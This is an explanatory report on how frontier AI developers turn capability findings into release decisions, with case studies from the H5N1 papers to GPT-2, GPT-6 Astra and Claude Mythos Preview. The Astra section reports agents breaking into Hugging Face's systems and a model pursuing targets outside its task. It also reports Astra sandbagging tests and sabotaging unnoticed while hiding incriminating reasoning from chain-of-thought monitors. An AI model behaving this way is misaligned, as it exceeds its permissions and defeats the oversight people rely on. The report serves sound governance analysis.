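# Capability findings and deployment decisions in frontier AI

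## What a capability finding is and which decisions follow it

A capability finding is evidence that an AI model can do a stated task under stated test conditions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained GPT-2, a text-writing model from OpenAI, on four collections of extremist writing, and it produced text that stayed consistent with each ideology. The experiment showed that people with that skill, that material and a copy of the model could produce synthetic propaganda. It could not show whether any extremist group would make the effort or whether readers would believe the result.

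Application is the step from the finding to use, when someone releases the model, works with it in-house, or acts on its output. For most abilities this step usually goes unnoticed, as when a company sells a model that translates better than the last one. The decision is harder for dual-use abilities, which serve both protective and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to an engineer who wants to repair them and to a thief who wants to get in. A developer can't decide what to do about such an ability from the test result alone, because the decision also depends on facts outside the test, such as who else can already do the same thing and how fast the people at risk could protect themselves.

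### Four decisions

Whoever has such a finding must decide whether to announce it, how much of the method to publish, who outside the company may use the model, and whether the developer may keep using it for its own work. People often call all of this "release", which obscures how much the answers can differ. A company can announce a model without letting outsiders use it, sell access to a model while keeping the training method secret, or work with a model for months without telling anyone that it exists.

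The developer's own use of a model gets the least attention, since the model isn't released outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case. The company had allowed limited internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole run of actions, and then restored limited access.

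These decisions also differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. OpenAI could switch internal access off and on again, and any company can close a customer's account. But nobody can withdraw a published method from the people who have read it, or recall a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) once others have downloaded them. This irreversibility is the clearest argument for delay, though delay has drawbacks too.

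### The range of access

Developers can give outsiders more or less access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. At the most closed level, only the developer can run the model, and in the most secret cases only a select group inside the company knows of it. Internal deployment means that staff use the model for their own work. With hosted access, the developer runs the model on its own servers and outsiders type into a web page or an app. An application programming interface, or API, lets outsiders' software send requests to those servers, sometimes with extra functions such as fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own data. The next level is downloadable models, usually called open weights when anyone can copy, alter and run them. In a fully open system, the developer also publishes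 the training data and code. In the remaining level, gradual or staged release, the developer widens access in steps, moving through the other levels.

At several of these levels, the developer can also choose between trusted access, which gives only vetted users the restricted functions, and general availability, which is open to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms.

A developer gives up control as it makes a model more open. On its own servers it can track what users do, limit how many requests they send and revoke their access. People who have downloaded a model can strip out its content filters, and the developer will probably never know. Restricting downloads to vetted researchers doesn't work well either, because a researcher can pass the file to a colleague. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights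 later, but they leaked after 12 days. But openness also lets outsiders audit a model and adapt it to needs that the developer never thought of. Solaiman also counts the concentration of power in a few rich companies as a drawback of keeping models closed, which capability tests don't measure.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Decisions about announcing a result and publishing its method are decisions about sharing information, and much of the vocabulary for the dangers of sharing it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the forms it distinguishes are data hazards, which lie in specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, and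 idea hazards, which can arise from a general idea without such details. For example, the idea that fission could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs, and a working bomb shows every rival that the effort can succeed.

Bostrom adds the attention hazard, which can arise even from facts already published. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and public discussion of what defenders fear most shortens the search.

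Knowing that something is possible differs from knowing how to do it, and either can be dangerous. A developer who announces a result but withholds the method removes the data hazard but not the idea hazard. Withholding the method gives little protection if a competent team could work it out in a few weeks, and much more if the work requires rare materials or years of practice. Silence can also be risky because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is worth having.

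Bostrom aimed only to catalogue the harms of information, and he expressly left open how they compare with its benefits. A US advisory board had to make that comparison the same year his paper appeared.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished manuscripts. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both described mutations that let H5N1, a bird-flu virus, pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model how influenza spreads among people.

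The manuscripts contained both sorts of knowledge. They showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, which was important for public health because nobody had been sure the virus had that capacity. They also showed how it could do so, by identifying the particular mutations. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board feared that others could use these specifics to build such a strain. In December, as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* recounts, it recommended withholding the key details from publication, so that the general finding could be published without instructions for reproducing it.

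The board then received new evidence. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a technical consultation where experts discussed unpublished data and the authors clarified their results. The WHO advised full publication of both papers, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Both authors revised their manuscripts. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned them, and considered new field data and classified security information. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications.

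The majority still saw dual-use concerns in both papers. Its stated reasons suggest that it was influenced most by a different reading of the experiments. The mutations did not appear to yield a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to travel through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. The board wanted the papers to leave out any added information that would allow someone to build such a virus.

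The benefits of publishing the details had also grown, because new data on how the virus was evolving in the wild suggested that knowledge of specific mutations could improve surveillance and the choice of strains for vaccines. Kawaoka told Scientific American that he had been able to explain how few mutations the circulating viruses needed to acquire the key change. Surveillance teams wanted the details because they needed to know which mutations to look for. Redaction might also lead other countries to see the United States as withholding health information, and pandemic preparedness depends on their cooperation.

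Redaction is much easier to defend if health officials with a real need can obtain the full text, but NSABB noted that no workable mechanism for this kind of trusted access existed. It urged the government to create one quickly because it expected that findings requiring such access would soon appear.

The six dissenters, a third of the voting members, read the same Fouchier manuscript and concluded that the viruses spread through the air and appeared as pathogenic as the parent strain. They therefore thought the data were immediately enabling. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve along other paths and the surveillance systems of the day could not detect a highly transmissible strain in real time. Even with the authors available to answer questions, the dissenters disagreed with the majority about both what the finding was and what to do with it.

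The board also complained that these questions had reached it far too late, after the research was done and the papers were written. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that on 29 March the US government launched a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Seven years later, AI researchers had a similar argument over a much milder hazard. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Given an opening, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though getting a good sample took a few tries and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

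OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. Press coverage soon adopted the phrase "too dangerous to release", as The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* noted. OpenAI itself was more tentative, calling the decision an experiment and writing that it was not sure the decision was right.

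By May, OpenAI had turned the experiment into a plan to release the four sizes one at a time, use what it learned from each release to judge the next, and meanwhile share the larger models with outside research partners. The credibility scores in the table come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of the partners.

| Public release, 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the text, out of 10 |
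|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI used the scores directly in its last decision, writing that the small gain from the 774-million-parameter model to the full one made it more inclined to release the full model. In May it had used a different argument, that many actors could already train something similar to the 355-million-parameter model. This is reasoning from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

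Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse by watching public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people, most with little technical skill, discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code. They acknowledged that this monitoring could miss state-backed groups, which do not plan in public, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

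Detection worked less well than its reported accuracy of about 95% suggests. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need 99.9% or better. If 100 posts in 10,000 are synthetic and the detector errs 5% of the time on both synthetic and human posts, it catches 95 synthetic posts and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so about five in six of its alarms are false.

The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence either way. The public did not have the full model for nearly all of those nine months, so the delay may have prevented harm, or there may have been little to fear. The 774-million-parameter model is a better test, because readers found its output almost as convincing as the full model's and anyone could download it from August. But that allowed only about three months of observation, and only of people who discuss their plans on open forums.

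The lasting objection to withholding GPT-2 was that others could copy the work. OpenAI had conceded this on the first day, claiming only that withholding the model would limit who could copy it at first and allow time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who also replicated the model, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking with other researchers, he decided not to publish it.

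Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University report in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no earlier experience in language modelling reproduced many of GPT-2's results using about $50,000 of cloud computing. The group adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and then published their weights. They argued that delaying release relies on the model being hard to copy, and that GPT-2 was not. They added that large language models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text, so publishing the weights would also help people detect it.

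OpenAI largely came to accept the first point. In its November report, it accepted that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy, and it finished the staged release partly to give other developers a complete test case. The price of copying the model kept falling. Tom's Hardware covered one reproduction in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of a model of that class at around $20.

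Still, in August 2019 nobody had yet published a full-size model, and several groups that could have, including the Grover team, were choosing to withhold their largest versions. This restraint spread for about half a year, until one of the capable groups was no longer willing to wait. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Chip Huyen, then at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for work so easy to replicate but might be valuable as a precedent.

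People who were at OpenAI when it released GPT-2 still disagree with the company about the lesson. In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of the model as "outsized caution", which it attributed to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that no part of the decision had rested on that belief, and that the company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He was more worried that if developers need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they may wait, they will hardly ever wait. Jack Clark, who was also involved, has compared the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the date right.

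### Four views

After GPT-2, most developers chose to release their models with added safeguards rather than withhold them. But in 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations (Understanding AI, *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*). The dispute over such decisions has four positions.

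Some people would release the model widely. They expect others to have the same capability soon, and they think delay mostly hurts the honest users and researchers who would have used the model or found its faults.

Others would give defenders access first, so that the people who maintain important systems can repair them before attackers get an equally good tool.

On a more restrictive view, the developer should keep the model in-house until it has safeguards it can trust. Few outsiders can then examine this powerful system, and the risk shifts to what happens inside the company.

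The remaining view is that the developer should not decide, because it has a financial and reputational stake in the answer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) contains an early and modest version of this view, in which a neutral "staged release board" would choose who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing their access.

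## How company safety frameworks turn a test result into a release decision

For now, the developer usually decides whether to release a model, under a policy it wrote itself. These policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, define capability thresholds in writing and in advance, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Safeguards limit the harm a model can do. A company may train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, monitor what users do, or guard the weights against theft.

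A company writes the rule early so that its staff can argue about it before a launch date depends on the outcome. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with the evaluation group METR to pitch the idea of such policies in 2023, describes one original goal as creating forcing functions for developers. If a company has declared it unsafe to train a model of a certain ability without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to finish those protections in time.

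### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can describe a plausible and measurable path to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be something people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or irreversible. Persuasion did not fit these criteria, so in 2025 OpenAI moved it from the framework to its ordinary usage rules.

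Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier. In biology, for instance, a High model would give a novice with basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches Critical when it creates an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI promises to have safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

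Testers start with elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and training to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI tests a variant that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Automated tests come first, and each has a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers can then check the automated results with slower studies, including laboratory trials and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful results out of the model.

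OpenAI staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or concludes that it needs more evidence to judge. A high score alone doesn't settle the question, because the group also weighs how sound the test was and what else it knows about the model.

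If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list how severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, match safeguards to each possibility, and estimate the remaining risk. They consider malicious users separately from misalignment, in which the model itself acts against the intentions of its developers or users. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, further tests or stronger protections.

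OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but the framework gives nobody else the power to overrule the chief executive.

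For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results in each area, its reasons for deploying and, for models above High, its safeguards. Most of this goes into the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI may redact material to protect safety or its intellectual property. It promises outside testing only if a suitable tester is available and it thinks the deployment needs a deeper look.

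### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic relies more on written argument than on a fixed sequence of checks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, which reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. One covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers replacing the rare experts a team would need to make novel ones. The third covers misaligned systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research. Cybersecurity has no threshold of its own.

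Anthropic pairs its own plan for each threshold with a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers protect their models well enough to stop well-funded groups from tricking them or stealing their weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early.

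Anthropic would consider the threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation plausibly explained much of the change. It has revised this test twice since February and concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and on any in-house models that pose markedly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Staff specialists draft the report, and colleagues check it for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect training and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside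 trustees who help choose the board. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, for example in the system card.

Anthropic must disclose where it redacted the public version of a report, and at least 200 employees can read the unredacted one. It must bring in an outside reviewer if the Trust asks for a review, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions leave readers unable to judge the conclusions. The Trust approves the reviewers, who can't hold a financial interest in the company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ordinarily needs an outsider's agreement to release a model, and at both companies the executive who accepts the risk is also responsible for revenue.

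### What version 3 of the RSP changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's commitment was simpler. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, and the company had to determine which level applied to each new model.

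In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally. It commits only to what it expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do, and recommends the rest. It argues that if one developer pauses to build protections while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

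Anthropic replaced the old promise with new duties to explain itself. Besides the Risk Reports, it must keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which it grades its own progress, though it does not treat them as hard commitments. It also found that defining future protections as fixed lists of controls was too rigid, so it now sets out the argument a developer would have to make about the risk.

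*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the change a mixed review. GovAI values the extra transparency but notes that it still depends largely on self-reporting. It would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

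GovAI's preference for honesty is reasonable, but the change makes Anthropic harder to hold to account. Outsiders could ask whether the safeguards required by version 2.2 existed, but under version 3 they have to judge whether Anthropic's reasoning is good, often with part of the evidence redacted.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has much the same design. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and testers run early-warning evaluations to check whether a model is approaching one. When a model reaches a level, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company reviews it before an external launch. For abilities in AI research, the company also conducts a review before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities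 if a model reaches a level and poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety.

That version added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. So the same finding about a model's ability to influence people could trigger a formal review at one company and not at the other.

### When a rival ships first

All three companies have written down what they might do if a competitor is less careful. Google DeepMind stated in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures in it may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

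OpenAI sets fixed safeguard requirements, but it may lower them in a given area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even when OpenAI doesn't use this exception, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether OpenAI's safeguards suffice, which could weaken the safeguards required without a formal rule change.

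Anthropic instead commits to delay in only two situations. If it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that capability level can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections and to delay if necessary.

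The gap arises when a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic may then go ahead by arguing that its own model adds little marginal risk. If it does, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report.

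These clauses require companies to know things about one another that they often can't find out. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. OpenAI would have to verify a rival's safeguards from outside. A company under commercial pressure may also be too ready to believe its rivals are careless.

### GPT-6 Astra: Critical, and released

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply Critical, the top threshold of its framework, for the first time. It had placed earlier models no higher than High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and test results a few days old.

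OpenAI acted as though Astra might have crossed the threshold, although it had not yet declared that it had. It isolated test environments, tightened security for the model's weights, monitored Astra wherever it worked as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new controls. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing.

A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and building working exploits of all severity levels for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is devising and carrying out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

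On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the threshold is mostly about unknown flaws and because OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that a model may have seen a test's answers in training.

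OpenAI therefore built an internal version of the test from 20 high-severity flaws that had been disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran code of its choice on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, while producing much less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in an attack. OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing, Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

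The results that most closely matched the threshold's wording came from assessments led by human experts. Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file, escaping the sandbox meant to contain hostile code. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and these results cover a browser and an operating system, so the designation still took some judgement.

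The designation meant that OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against Astra itself. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so about five times as many requests got through.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company builds a fixed set of jailbreak tests of this kind. The prompts come from attacker models instructed to defeat GPT models, so older models score badly partly by design. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in Astra's training, which makes Astra's improvement over the older models more convincing.

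An attacker can also keep trying, so OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. This is not an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring behind the refusals.

OpenAI also held some functions back. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, but still helps with defensive work such as secure code review. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access programme. It made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assessed as higher-risk. OpenAI warned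 that honest users would face some disruption, because its monitors might pause a long-running task unrelated to security, and that for API customers the task would stop instead of pausing.

The evidence about Astra's own conduct is harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest tasks in that test and planted tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

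OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which weakens part of the safety case. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers. Astra had more control over this text and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer security restrictions overall. Still, the framework requires the safeguards for a Critical model to hold up against any such ability the company discovers, and monitoring was one of Astra's main safeguards.

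It is less clear than the announcements suggest that the release followed the framework. The general rule in the 2025 text allows OpenAI to deploy a Critical model once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Under the stricter cybersecurity entry, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the text contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it does not seem to have published a numbered successor to version 2 before the launch. Instead, on the day it made the designation, it described in a blog post the protections it considered necessary.

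That timing matters because it meant the instruction to halt never clearly applied. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical only when it also considered the safeguards ready, so the model was never officially Critical while the safeguards were officially missing. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had paused parts of its training and in-house work weeks earlier, before it was sure of the finding. Waiting for certainty would have been less careful. But OpenAI still chose the date on which the halt could begin, even though it was the company that had to obey it.

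### OpenAI's revisions since August 2026

OpenAI had already conceded that the framework needed more than minor changes. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, it promised an approach that would go beyond the current text and connect the safeguards for training and deployment. The 2025 framework applies mainly in the period shortly before a release, but by August OpenAI was more worried about what models might do during training and testing.

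OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, under this approach.

The post is vaguer about who judges. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, while the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing every deployment within its scope. The post may be loosely worded, or some stage reviews may never reach the group.

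OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The company wrote that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

By December OpenAI was arguing for industry-wide thresholds. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence* (2026, in Greek), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed that developers show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They argued that common standards would let companies keep developing without disadvantaging the more cautious ones. OpenAI said it had paused training, and weakened its competitive position, without knowing whether other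 laboratories applied comparable standards.

The proposal doesn't settle how it would be enforced, and its measure of capability has problems. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity would also measure only indirectly the abilities people fear, since it would be hard to infer from a score that a model can, for example, break out of a browser's sandbox.

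### Claude Mythos Preview: low catastrophic risk, and withheld

Five months before the Astra launch, Anthropic decided against general availability for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for this reason, Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of partners who maintain important software, and only for defensive security work, in an arrangement called Project Glasswing.

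In the card's risk assessment, Anthropic went through the threats in its policy one by one and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low overall, which might have led a reader to expect a normal launch.

| Threat | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Anthropic's judgement of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Hard to be confident; Anthropic applied strong safeguards anyway | Very low but not negligible |
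| Novel chemical and biological weapons | No | Low, with substantial uncertainty, even if the model were generally available |
| Misaligned models | The threat applies, as it did to some earlier models | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Automated research | No, but with less confidence than for any earlier model | Little changed from the last Risk Report |

The evidence behind these judgements was uneven. For novel weapons, Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, though experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. Anthropic took this to mean that the model multiplies skills people already have but does not replace scarce specialists.

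Anthropic had less evidence about automated research. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, and the company had to argue that the extra speed came from something other than AI doing the research. More generally, the model had reached the top of the scale on many objectively scored tests, so Anthropic relied more on noisy trends and its staff's impressions. It also reported finding oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

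In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that its decision did not stem from RSP requirements. This fits the policy, which has no cyber threshold and uses "catastrophic" for extreme outcomes such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's separate framework for its legal duties sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths from a single incident or a billion dollars in damage. A wave of computer break-ins at hospitals and banks could do enormous harm and still fall short of the RSP's definition. Anthropic could therefore consistently rate catastrophic risk as low and still judge general release too dangerous.

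The same finding would have had different consequences under OpenAI's framework. Its High threshold for cybersecurity includes automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations, and Mythos Preview seems to have done this. OpenAI would then have had to write a Safeguards Report before any external deployment, even to a few partners.

### Whether the RSP governed the decision

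Critics of the policy argue that it failed in the situation it was written for. Anthropic withheld its most capable model yet from the public, but the policy that was supposed to connect findings with decisions had no bearing on the outcome. In the critics' view, people outside the company were relying on its discretion and had no assurance that it would be as cautious with the next model, when a competitor might be closer or the potential sales larger.

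A safety policy can be read as a minimum, which a company may always exceed. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that its commitments do not prevent it from refusing to train or deploy a model in other circumstances. It clarified this point in version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, five days before the system card appeared. It also describes the RSP as only one part of its approach to safety.

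This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help anyone predict what Anthropic will do, which was a large part of the case for writing such policies. If cyber ability can justify withholding a model, a reader would expect the policy to specify how much ability is enough and what safeguards would permit a release. Anthropic has revised the RSP three times since the card came out and has not added a cyber threshold. It may have a good reason, since it wants to limit the document to the most extreme risks, but this leaves its most consequential release decision of the spring without a written standard.

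In April, the threshold for novel weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such people more productive. It applied a stricter interpretation, which required help closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text, which it did on 26 May. The new wording is clearer and probably closer to what Anthropic originally meant. But a company that reinterprets its threshold after seeing test results will appear to have moved it, even if its reasons are sound.

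Another complaint is that Anthropic published a required discussion of the model's risks late. Staff began widespread use of an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review of its alignment and on the same day version 3.0 took effect. The system card followed 42 days later. By Anthropic's account in the card, it must publish the discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model, and on that reading the discussion was on time.

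The current text also covers models that only staff can use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. 42 days might therefore be too long, depending on when the company made that determination. Because the 30 days don't start on the first day of use, a slow internal assessment also postpones the deadline.

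## The case for releasing models widely

Anthropic alone decided who would get Mythos Preview, and people who favour wide release object to a developer making that decision alone, even when it judges well. They argue that a worrying test result means little until it is compared with what people could already do without the model, and that withholding a model mostly hurts people who had no part in the decision. Some would accept general availability, where the developer keeps running the model. Others want open weights, and most of their arguments apply fully only when outsiders have their own copy.

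### What outsiders gain

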